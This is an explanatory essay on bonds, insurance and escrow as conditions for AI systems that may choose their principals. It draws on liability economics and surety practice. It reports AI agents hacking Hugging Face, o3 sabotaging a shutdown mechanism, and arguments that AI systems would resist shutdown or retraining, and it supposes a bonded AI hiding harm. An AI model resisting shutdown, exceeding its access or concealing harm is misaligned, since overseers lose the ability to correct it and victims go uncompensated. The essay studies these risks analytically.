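# Bonding, insurance and escrow as conditions for letting AI systems work for principals they choose

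## AI systems that choose whom they work for, and the accountability objection

Companies own the AI systems in use today and decide what work those systems do. A few legal scholars and philosophers want to change this for more capable systems. Under their proposals, an AI system could hold money and make contracts in its own name, and so could leave one principal (the person or organisation it works for) for another. One objection is that nobody would answer for the harm such a system does, since it could damage one business and be working for another by the time anyone noticed. One reply is that an AI system should be allowed to choose its principals only if a surety bond, liability insurance or money in escrow would cover the harm it might do, so that victims could be paid even after it had moved on.

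Few writers set out this reply in full. Its parts are spread across work on legal personhood for AI systems, the economics of liability, the insurance market, and the history of people who needed someone else's bond before they could work or live free. Most of that work addresses other questions.

A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay claimants, up to a fixed sum, if the bonded party (here the AI system) fails in a duty. The third party, called the surety, can then recover the money from the bonded party. Under liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and pays what the insured owes to those it harms. The insurer normally bears that loss itself rather than recovering it from the insured. In escrow, a neutral party or a computer program holds assets and releases or forfeits them on stated conditions, so the assets are in place before any harm happens. The bond poster is whoever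 supplies the money or the promise under any of these arrangements.

### What choosing a principal would require

To choose whom it works for, an AI system would need at least four legal powers: to make contracts, to hold property, to sue and be sued, and to leave. Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend most of these in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, as part of a package of rights centered on contract. Property rights come next, because without them a government or a private person could seize whatever the system earned. The right to bring tort claims (suits for wrongful injury) protects the bargaining, because humans' offers to an AI system resemble threats if they may destroy it at will.

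An AI system that can make contracts must also be open to being sued, since a promise binds only a party that a court can reach. Leaving a principal requires more than the ability to contract and be sued. Under present law, an owner can forbid an AI system to make any agreement that does not benefit the owner, and can delete a system that refuses to work. A right to change principals would take both powers from the owner.

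In practice, people must also be able to tell which AI system they are dealing with. Software is easy to copy, so a bond that follows a system from one principal to the next is worthless if nobody can tell which running program it covers. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this addressability, meaning that an AI system has a stable name or location at which others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. They suggest providing it through registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identity. They are referring to persistent agents, which keep a memory and adapt over time, rather than the underlying model, on which many agents may run at once.

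### The case for such rights

Salib and Goldstein argue first from human safety. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable and as self-directed as people, to have goals that diverge in part from their owners' goals. The owner then has reason to switch the system off or retrain it, and the system has reason to resist. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against 0), so both attack and end with 1,000.

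An agreement not to fight would not help, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on small, ordinary contracts. Without courts, a buyer and a seller face the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Each gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, while a party that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a court awards damages that reduce the cheat's payoff to 2, performing becomes the better choice. The two sides can then keep trading at 3 a round, and after 1,667 rounds each has more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would have brought. The numbers are schematic and ignore discounting, and the result requires a series of trades with no fixed last round. It also requires humans to have something that AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think humans will, perhaps for a long time, but concede that the argument fails if humans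 do not.

The drop from 5 to 2 matters a great deal, and it happens only if a court can take money from the party in breach. An AI system with contract rights but no money could break a contract and lose only future business. So the safety argument itself seems to depend on having something to back the AI system's promises, regardless of what strangers would want.

The same two writers make a second case, based on economic growth, in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They treat AGI labour under present law as unfree labour and list four drawbacks: less effort, less innovation, misallocated labour and weaker legal accountability. Their historical evidence includes Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that the end of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by between 39% and 86% and total GDP by nearly 18%. Their example of misallocated labour involves a change of principal,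 as they assume that OpenAI would not let its best models work as AI researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, however valuable the work. They suggest that developers could still profit if their systems worked elsewhere, by taking a share of what those systems earn.

Serfdom is a doubtful guide to software, because the comparison holds only if AI systems respond to reward and expropriation roughly as people do. The essay has much weaker evidence for that, namely that current systems sometimes adapt their outputs to goals of their own.

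Other writers start from the welfare of AI systems, because they think some may soon be able to suffer. Salib and Goldstein describe these writers as proposing negative rights, such as a bar on arbitrary shutdown, which would not by themselves let a system leave to work for someone else. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such rights would last, because each one burdens the humans who grant it. The rights can also fail outright in their model. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can both give the AI system the 1,000 it needs to stay peaceful and leave humans better off than the 3,000 they could have had by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein add that a system free to choose its work might protect its own welfare better than a rule would.

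### Who answers for AI harm in late 2026

Under current American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the people and companies behind an agent that causes harm: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that packaged it, the business that deployed it, and the employee who set it to work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, classes a computer program as an instrument of its user, so the user cannot argue in defense that the program acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer. Those behind an agent do dispute which of them should pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's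 new commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

The law is weakest where a charge depends on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, generally requires intentional conduct, and a company may not have known what its agents were doing.

That gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI had created broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and said that it "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI attributed the activity mainly to a research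 model that it used only internally. It has since notified dozens of third parties about what its agents did to them.

OpenAI faces two lawsuits over the conduct of its AI systems. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition statutes. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar new models that lack safeguards approved by a third party. OpenAI is fighting the nonprofit's suit, citing the technical report it published, its slower development and a model it held back.

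In this case, an identifiable company with a great deal of money answered for what its AI systems had done. Within the month, Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, so a claimant would have known where to send the claim. This does not establish that OpenAI paid Hugging Face anything.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, partly to close the gap over intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. On 9 November Dickinson Wright still described the bill as one that might pass. Crowell & Moring's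 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for several kinds of AI law but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Even when not at fault, a manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury and some damage to property and data caused by a defect. It can avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, unless the cause, such as a software update, was still within its control.

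Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted statutes against AI personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property. Delaware may take a more permissive approach. John Nay, who runs the firm Norm Ai, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, have proposed an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage day to day and which could own property, incur debts, sue and be sued. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they explain that a single member, human or corporate, would have to keep the company adequately capitalised but would not otherwise be liable for its debts. They mention no right for the AI manager to replace that member, so the proposal provides for property and contracts but not for the AI to leave one principal for another. The legislature can take up the draft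 in January 2027. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) summarises the views of critics, some of whom see the form mainly as a shield for its owners. They ask what happens if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, and whether Delaware should also require insurance or a parent company's guarantee. Such requirements would come close to the bond proposal, which applies to AI systems that can choose their principals.

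### The accountability objection

Had OpenAI's agents been free to leave in August 2026, OpenAI would still have had to answer for July. The harder case has one more move in it. An AI system leaves its developer and works for a first principal of its own choosing. There it does some harm, and it then moves to a second principal before the victim finds out. The objection runs:

1. The developer no longer controls an AI system that has left it.
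2. The new principal did not cause the harm that the system did earlier.
3. The AI system itself owns nothing.
4. So the victim has nobody to sue.

The argument is incomplete because it leaves out the first principal, for whom the system was working at the time. Today that principal would be the natural defendant, since the AI system was its instrument. The right to make contracts puts this in doubt, because a party that bargains on its own account looks more like an independent contractor than a tool, and at common law a client is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs. The first principal may also have closed down. The objection therefore needs the further premise that the first principal cannot be held to account, which is plausible but not certain if AI systems have contract rights.

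Premise 1 is true about control, but developers can be liable on other grounds. The Hawley–Murphy bill would penalise a developer for failing to build safeguards, a failure that occurs before the system leaves. The European directive lets a claimant recover for a defect that existed when the product reached the market. A developer's best defence is that the system changed after it left, through what it learned or what a later principal did to it, and this defence grows stronger the longer the system has been away.

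Premise 3 describes present law, which the proposal would change. In their growth essay, Salib and Goldstein treat accountability as a reason to give AI systems rights. They complain that the law now reaches these systems only by a "bankshot" off an imperfect human proxy, and say that rights would let courts hold the systems themselves to account. This works for an AI system with savings, but a newly independent one has none, and one that has earned money may spend it on computing power before a judgment arrives. In either case the system is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court awards.

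Leibo and colleagues give the clearest example of the problem, an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there is no responsible person to find. Their answer comes from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim if the owners do not appear. They suggest that courts might likewise seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. Seizing the capital is a sound approach if the agent has any, but seizing the software is more awkward. A court can sell a ship because the ship is property, but selling an AI system that had won the right to choose its principal would take that right away.

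Each instrument answers a different part of the argument. Escrow contradicts premise 3 in substance, though not always in legal title, because someone has set assets aside for the AI system's victims and those assets stay in place when the system moves. Insurance leaves premise 3 true, since the AI system is as poor as before, but the insurer pays the people it harms, so its poverty no longer leaves them uncompensated. A surety bond undermines the conclusion by adding a party, not mentioned in the premises, against whom the victim can claim. Premise 2 fails if the new principal posts the bond itself and agrees to cover earlier harm, because it must then pay whether or not it caused that harm. None of the instruments changes premise 1, because an insurer or surety may attach conditions to its backing but the developer does not regain control.

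A bond guarantees a duty, and liability insurance pays a debt, but an AI system that the law treats as a mere instrument has neither duties nor debts. Either the law must allow AI systems to owe something, or the bond or insurance contract must specify which harms trigger payment.

### Compensation, deterrence and answerability

The objection that "nobody will answer for it" can refer to a lack of compensation, deterrence or answerability. Compensation means that victims receive the money they are owed. Deterrence means that whoever could have prevented the harmful act, whether the developer, the principal or the AI system, is worse off because of it. Answerability means that someone must explain what happened, correct it and bear a sanction.

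A solvent company that controls its own AI systems can meet all these demands at once, which may be why people seldom separate them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's report and notices are forms of answerability, as is the suit that names its chief executive. OpenAI also lost something by holding back the model, which bears on deterrence. None of this shows whether anyone received compensation. Hawley's case for liability is largely about deterrence. At a hearing on 30 September, he predicted that companies would train their models more carefully if they expected to be liable (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

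Once an AI system can leave its principal, an arrangement can meet one demand for accountability without meeting the others. An insurer can pay a victim in full while the developer, the former principal and the AI system lose nothing. Escrowed money that belongs to the AI system may deter it, if it cares about money, but does not deter a developer that released it carelessly. A company whose files an AI system has copied may also want to know what was taken and where it went, which the bond poster may not know.

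## How much money must stand behind an AI system

A bond must cover the whole loss to compensate a victim fully, but the sum that would make an AI system careful may be smaller or larger. Economists have explained why by studying people and companies that cannot pay for the harm they do. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account, which applies to software with few changes as long as the software responds to losing money.

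### Care when there is little to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers a party whose activity may cause harm of size h. The party chooses how much care to take, and x is the cost of that care. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as care rises, though each further unit of care achieves less than the one before. The cost to everyone taken together is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

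x + p(x)h

A party that must pay for all the harm it causes bears exactly this cost, so it chooses the level of care that makes the total as small as possible. A party whose assets, w, are less than h can lose only w. It therefore minimises a different total:

x + p(x)w

A party whose assets (w) are less than the harm it could cause (h) takes too little care, because lowering the chance of harm saves it a fraction of w rather than of h. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 like a judgment of $30,000. If the party's assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

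Suppose an AI system's work has a 10% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm, and precautions costing $3,000 a year would cut that chance to 2%. The precautions would prevent $8,000 of expected harm a year, so the system ought to take them. But if it has only $20,000 at stake, they reduce its own expected losses by only $1,600, and it does better to skip them. It gains from taking them only if it has more than $37,500 at stake, since 8% of $37,500 is $3,000.

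The table gives the system's expected yearly cost at four levels of stake, counting both precautions and expected losses.

| At stake | Cost without precautions | Cost with precautions | Does the system take them? | Victim's shortfall if harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $3,400 | No | $80,000 |
| $37,500 | $3,750 | $3,750 | Either way costs the same | $62,500 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $4,200 | Yes | $40,000 |
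| $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes | None |

A bond just above $37,500 is enough to make this system careful. A careful system still causes harm 2% of the time, though, and the bond would then leave the victim about $62,500 short. A bond of $100,000 would pay the victim in full but would not make the system any more careful.

The larger bond changes which work the system accepts. With $37,500 at stake, a year's work has an expected cost of $3,750 to a careful system but $5,000 to society ($3,000 in precautions and $2,000 in expected harm). The system will therefore accept work worth $4,000, even though society would be better off if nobody did it. This distortion disappears only when the stake equals the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

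These figures assume that every victim traces the harm to the AI system and claims, which is doubtful when the system can change principals. If only half of victims succeed, the system's expected loss is half its stake, so $75,000 must be at risk to give it a reason to take precautions. If fewer than three in eight succeed, the necessary stake exceeds the harm. A bond that covers only victims' losses then cannot make the system careful, however large the bond is, and the law would have to add a penalty.

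The example also assumes strict liability, under which the system owes damages whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a system that took proper care owes nothing. Precautions then remove its whole expected loss instead of most of it, so they are worthwhile for a system with at least $30,000 to lose. Shavell shows that, in general, a negligence rule induces proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. However, people harmed by a careful system receive nothing.

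Shavell assumes that care is effort, which does not reduce the money available to pay a judgment. This fits software badly, because an AI system that checks its work uses computing power, which someone must buy. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that the results depend on this assumption. Dropping it makes little difference in the invented example. If the system pays for precautions from its own stake, a court has $3,000 less to take, and the threshold falls from $37,500 to $36,750. If someone else has posted the bond, the threshold does not fall.

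An AI system with few assets would probably not choose to buy liability insurance. Shavell points out that when someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward the $70,000 they could never have paid. This weak incentive to insure is the economic case for making insurance compulsory.

### Requiring assets or requiring insurance

A government could require each party to own a minimum amount of assets before it may work, or let parties make up the amount with insurance. Shavell (2005) compares the two rules in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

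A minimum asset rule keeps out the parties with the least to lose, who would take the least care and be the readiest to do work that is not worth the risk, but it does not make the parties it admits any more careful. It also keeps out poor parties whose work would have been worth more than the harm it caused. Because this work is lost, Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the harm. Suppose the minimum equals the harm and the government lowers it slightly. The newly admitted parties own almost enough to pay for the harm in full, so their incentives are almost right. Society loses very little from their mistakes, while their useful work is a clear gain.

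Shavell also argues that a minimum is justified only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In the invented example, that harm is $10,000 a year. If the average AI system's work were worth more than that, Shavell's reasoning would favour letting systems with no assets work, even if they take no care, over shutting them out. A government might still want a minimum so that victims are paid, but it could not justify one by its effect on behaviour.

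A newly independent AI system has no assets, so a strict minimum-asset requirement would exclude it however valuable its work. Shavell's model treats each party's assets as fixed, but he notes that the best minimum is higher if parties can raise money, because the requirement then excludes fewer useful parties. AI systems could raise money through a third party's bond, so the minimum could be higher where they can find backers easily. It should still be lower than the harm they could cause, because backing costs money.

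Compulsory insurance keeps fewer people out of useful activities than a minimum asset rule does, because a premium is much smaller than the sum insured. Shavell imagines an activity that causes harm of 100 with a probability of 10%, whatever care anyone takes. One-third of people gain 15 from it and the rest gain 5. The expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part. The best minimum asset requirement is 50, because a person with 50 at risk expects to lose 5 and no longer profits from a gain of 5. But this rule also bars people with less than 50 who would gain 15. If everyone must be insured for the full 100, each person who takes part pays 10 in premiums and expected liability. People who gain 5 stay out, and people who gain 15 can take part with assets of only 10.

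The effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. In the AI example, an insurer that can verify the precautions would charge $2,000 for full cover if the system takes them and $10,000 if it does not, ignoring the insurer's own costs. Spending $3,000 on precautions then saves the system $8,000 in premiums, so its incentive matches society's even if it owns very little. Shavell proves that, when insurers can observe care, the best compulsory insurance rule is better than the best asset rule. Requiring cover for the full harm may still go too far, because some parties with useful work to do cannot afford the premium. Companies can often borrow against expected earnings, and an AI system with a signed contract might do the same.

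If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully covered system has no reason to take any, and the premium rises to $10,000. Partial cover can also weaken the incentive to take care, because paying the premium leaves the system with less to lose. An AI system with $38,000 of its own has just enough at stake to take precautions. If the law makes it insure the remaining $62,000, the premium is at least $1,240. The system then has less than the $37,500 it must have at stake to take precautions, so it stops taking them. An asset rule may be better in this case. The choice between the rules therefore depends heavily on how well insurers can observe an AI system's care and set premiums accordingly.

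Shavell argues that neither rule is much use when a company might harm only its own customers. Customers who know about the risk consider it when deciding what to buy and how much to pay, which gives the company a reason to be safe. A principal that hires an AI system is a customer in this sense, and can demand a bond or offer a lower fee. Strangers have no contract in which to demand anything, so the main argument for a compulsory bond is that the system might harm them.

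Shavell suspects that legislatures adopt these rules mainly to see victims paid, but he thinks incentives may justify them better. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. He cites a consultancy's estimate that American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with lawyers and others taking the rest. That is a good reason to be wary of lawsuits, but victims still need compensation. The accountability objection is partly that some victims are never paid, and a bond that paid without a lawsuit could deliver more of the money to them.

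### Oil wells and fuel tanks

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas companies to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. Premiums depended on a producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state administrative data to compare how small and large producers responded. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, if small companies had been taking risks of damage they could not pay for, because bankruptcy limited their losses, the law should have changed their behaviour most.

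Boomhower found that small producers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. High-cost production also fell, and some of it may have done more harm than good. The law did shut out activity, as Shavell's model predicts, but little of that activity seems to have been worth keeping. The same might be true of AI systems, since another system could often do the work of one that could not get a bond. The excluded system would bear the loss, though, and adding up gains and losses across society can hide that.

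Even so, the bonds behind Texas wells may not cover the cost of cleaning them up. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, collects bonds from companies before they begin to operate and sets the amount by the number of wells. It also reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, leaving many wells abandoned. Virginia Palacios of Commission Shift, a group critical of the regulator, predicts that taxpayers will have to pay to plug them. If she is right, the Texas bonds are like those in the invented example, large enough to improve behaviour but too small to cover the damage.

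A rule for AI systems would also have to specify what to count, and copies of a program are harder to count than wells. If ten copies of the system in the invented example did ten similar jobs behind one shared bond, a single accident could use up the whole bond, and the copies would have nothing more to lose. Assuming that accidents on different jobs are independent, the bond would have to be about $64,000 to make precautions worthwhile on all ten, which is more than one copy needs but far less than ten times as much. The shortfall for victims could be much worse, since several might claim on the same $64,000.

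Evidence on pricing comes from petrol stations. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, new federal rules in the late 1980s required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for cleaning up leaks and for harm to others. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up programs that subsidised the cost of complying and did not charge owners according to the risk each tank posed.

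Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of data on individual facilities to study what happened when a state ended its program and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. The switch reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in that state in eight years. Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they leaked. In an earlier version of the study (2009), Yin, Kunreuther and White valued the avoided clean-up costs and environmental harm at more than $400 million, or roughly $130,000 a leak.

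The tank owners were insured both before and after the switch, so the study measures the effect of charging by risk, not of requiring insurance. The Texas study is better evidence on the requirement. Insurers can also assess tanks fairly easily, by asking how old they are and what they are made of. How careful an AI system is depends mostly on what it does while working, which is closer to the case in which Shavell expects insurance to weaken incentives.

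Government penalties worked less well on small tank owners. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, conclude that fines after a leak are much less effective because small companies can escape them through bankruptcy. They also found that companies ignored orders to manage their risks properly. Like a bankrupt petrol station, an AI system with no assets cannot pay a fine, which suggests that threatening to fine it would achieve little unless someone had put up money beforehand.

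### Whether an AI system minds losing money

A bond can make the owners of oil wells and fuel tanks careful because they want to keep their money. If an AI system does not want to keep its money, then w in Shavell's formula is zero however much money the system has, and no bond will make it careful.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that capable AI systems will behave as though they want to keep their money. Such systems pursue goals and change course when they meet obstacles or costs. Every goal takes resources, especially computing power, which an AI system needs to run. Losing money to a court therefore makes any goal harder to reach. A competent system that knows this will avoid harmful conduct when the likely penalty outweighs the gain. The argument is a prediction about behaviour, so it does not require AI systems to feel fear or desire.

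For this to work, the loss has to fall on the right system. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is as happy for the other to get what she wants as to get it herself, Anna can hand her assets to Betty before a court seizes them. Copies of an AI system could be like either pair of twins, and an outsider may not know which.

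Their solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public record would name its owners. The owners would give a cryptographic key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with valid credentials as the company's act, so the company could not escape liability by blaming a subordinate program.

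If an A-corp harms someone, a court can take its assets, leaving the AI systems that run it with less to spend on their goals. Those systems therefore have reason to take care and to share control only with others whose goals are close to their own. Systems that choose badly will tend to lose the company's money, and the company will then fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to act as single agents that respond to liability, so nobody would have to decide which copies count as the same AI system.

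An AI system in an A-corp still cannot choose its principal, because the human owner stays in place. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose aims differ from the AI manager's could pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. But they think the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AI systems spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

An AI system's goals affect how large the stake must be, because Shavell's formula uses the amount that the system itself would lose. Suppose an A-corp has $100,000, and its AI manager cares only about private goals and expects to spend a fifth of the money on them. The manager has $20,000 at stake and, in the invented example, would skip the precautions. If the manager's goal is the company's success, the whole $100,000 is at stake.

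An A-corp can itself be judgment-proof. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested, though courts could make them pay more if they had left the company with too little capital. They expect customers to avoid A-corps that could not pay damages. But they acknowledge that a pedestrian struck by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with an A-corp, and for this and other reasons they would eventually make registration compulsory. Registration would help the pedestrian identify whom to sue, but the A-corp would still need capital or insurance to ensure that it could pay damages.

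The argument from resources is strongest for an AI system with a long-term goal. A system whose goal ends with tonight's task has no use for money next year, so the threat of losing that money would not deter it. A bond also would not restrain a system that could gain far more from one harmful act than it could forfeit. Arbel and colleagues discuss a version of this worry, in which an AI system behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. They reply that a system that profits from lawful trade has more to lose by turning against people, that courts could seize its assets, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend the legal order they depend on. But those profits would also make the system more powerful.

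Evidence about current models is less direct. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents already respond to disincentives within a task, for instance by moving work to the cloud when old hardware is slow. They have also built an online simulation in which anyone can change the legal incentives facing real language models and watch how the models respond, but their article reports no results from it. Such simulations are inherently limited because a model told in its instructions that it will be fined has no money to lose. If it becomes more careful, it may only be writing what a sensible character would do, and it might act differently over months of real work with real gains available.

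They cite an experiment with a more drastic stake. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, tested whether language models would let a computer shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of itself. Models that had already shown resistance resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

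Losing the ability to run is the most that an AI system could forfeit, so the result suggests that some models act to avoid a large enough loss. It does not show how they respond to money, because no model had to weigh a $37,500 forfeit against $3,000 of precautions. o3's behaviour also changed with a few words of the instruction, so it is hard to say what it was responding to. It reacted to the threatened loss by disabling the mechanism that would impose it. An AI system with a bond at stake might similarly hide the harm it did instead of preventing it, leaving fewer victims able to claim.

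If AI systems turn out not to respond to losing money, a bond can still influence the people behind them. Shavell notes that making one party liable for another's harm puts both parties' assets at risk, and that it improves care when the liable party can observe the other and insist on precautions. A bond poster that cannot recover its money from the AI system is in the liable party's position. The $37,500 threshold then applies to the bond poster, which will pay for the precautions if it can check that the system takes them. If it cannot check, it can only decide whether to back the system. Refusing to back a dangerous system would keep it from working, but a system that did get backing would not work more carefully as a result.

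## Surety bonds

Building contractors, car dealers and notaries in the United States often need a surety bond to work. A similar bond could compensate people harmed by an AI system, but sureties write their contracts for bonded parties that have assets, a track record and the legal power to sign.

The Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA), a trade group, describes surety bonds in *Surety bonds are an essential risk management tool*. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises the "obligee", the customer or government agency the bond protects, that the bonded party will carry out a contract or obey a law. Surety law calls the bonded party "the principal", which is confusing here because an AI system's principal is whoever it works for and might well be the obligee.

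### From application to repayment

A performance bond, for example, guarantees that a contractor will finish a building job. The customer asks for a bond in the contract documents, and the contractor applies for one through a broker. According to *The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction* (2019), an SFAA brochure, the surety checks the contractor's references, experience, equipment, credit history and bank relationship, and whether it has enough money to meet its obligations. The surety must also believe that the contractor keeps its promises.

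If the surety is satisfied, it agrees to pay up to a fixed maximum, called the penal sum. For federal building contracts above $150,000, that sum must generally equal the whole contract price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program* (2025). The SFAA brochure puts the premium at 0.5% to 3% of the contract amount, or $5,000 to $30,000 on a $1 million job. National Academies Press gives a similar range of 0.5% to 2%. The contractor includes the premium in its bid.

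To claim on a bond under the American Institute of Architects' standard form, a customer must warn the contractor and the surety, declare a default, end the contract and agree to hand over the unpaid part of the contract price. The surety then investigates and, if the claim is valid, can help the contractor finish, take over the job, find a replacement or pay damages.

These steps do not suit an injury to a stranger. Someone whose files an AI system has destroyed has no contract to end and no unpaid balance to hand over, so the bond would need another trigger, such as a court judgment. The bond's wording would matter a great deal, because courts generally hold a surety to its exact terms, whereas they usually read ambiguities in insurance policies against the insurer.

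After paying, the surety tries to recover its money from the bonded party. The common law gives it a right to repayment, but sureties also insist on an indemnity agreement before they issue a bond. Shahinian and Kantar, in *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, describe the usual terms:

- The bonded party repays whatever the surety pays in good faith, plus its legal costs, even if the claim turns out to have been unfounded.
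- The surety can settle a claim against the bonded party's wishes, unless the bonded party asks it to fight and deposits enough to cover the claim and the costs.
- The surety can demand collateral as soon as someone makes a claim, before anyone has established that the claim is valid.
- After a default, the surety can collect money that other customers owe the bonded party, including for work that no bond covers.
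- The surety can inspect the bonded party's books and electronic records, and can sign documents in its name.

Shahinian and Kantar write for sureties' claims staff, but they cite many American decisions that enforce such terms. An AI system that agreed to these terms could lose its savings over a claim it would have won in court. If it changed principals after a default, the surety could also collect the fees that the new principal owed the AI system.

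### How a bond differs from insurance

Unlike an insurer, which sets premiums to cover the claims it expects to pay, a surety expects to lose nothing, because it chooses bonded parties that are likely to perform and can repay it if they do not. HUB International, an insurance broker, describes the surety's premium as a fee for credit and notes that the bonded party keeps the economic risk.

A surety behaves much like a bank and prefers applicants that could pay a claim themselves. It asks others for collateral or a co-signer. If the bonded company has only a few owners, the surety usually requires them to sign too, and often their spouses, since some owners keep assets in a spouse's name.

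A surety bond deters harm better than full insurance because the surety can recover what it pays out from the bonded party. But the surety can recover only as much as the bonded party owns. A $100,000 bond on an AI system that owns $20,000 puts only $20,000 of the system's own money at risk.

### Performance, fidelity and licence bonds

A performance bond for an AI system would pay the principal that hired it if the system abandoned a project or did it badly, but would not pay a third party whom the system harmed. Principals can already demand such bonds, so there is little reason for the law to require them.

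A fidelity bond also protects the principal. An employer buys it to cover theft or fraud by its own staff, and in the United States public programs supply such bonds to employers that hire former prisoners. Despite its name, a fidelity bond works much like insurance. It might persuade a business to give an unfamiliar AI system access to its accounts, but it would not compensate anyone else the system harmed.

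A licence bond is the best fit for an AI system that might harm third parties, because the government requires it before anyone can do the work and the law specifies who may claim. California requires building contractors to post a $25,000 bond or a cashier's cheque. *A Guide to Contractor License Bonds* (2025), from the state's licensing board (CSLB), tells claimants to look up the surety on the board's website and send it their evidence. The surety investigates and decides whether to pay. If the contractor has posted a cheque instead, the claimant has to sue, because the board can release the money only under a court order.

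The board's website also lists each contractor's past bonds, so customers can find out which surety bonded the contractor when they signed their contract. A similar register would be valuable for AI systems that move between principals. Claimants on California's bonds, though, are mostly homeowners, workers and others who deal with the contractor. A law for AI systems would have to state that people who have had no dealings with the system can claim too.

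Prices for licence bonds depend heavily on the buyer's credit. BondExchange's *California Contractor License Bond*, a seller's price list, gives $141 to $1,625 a year for the $25,000 bond, or about 0.6% to 6.5% of the sum. NFP, a broker, gives 1% to 10% for surety bonds in general. These are sellers' estimates rather than official rates, and they apply to people and companies with credit histories.

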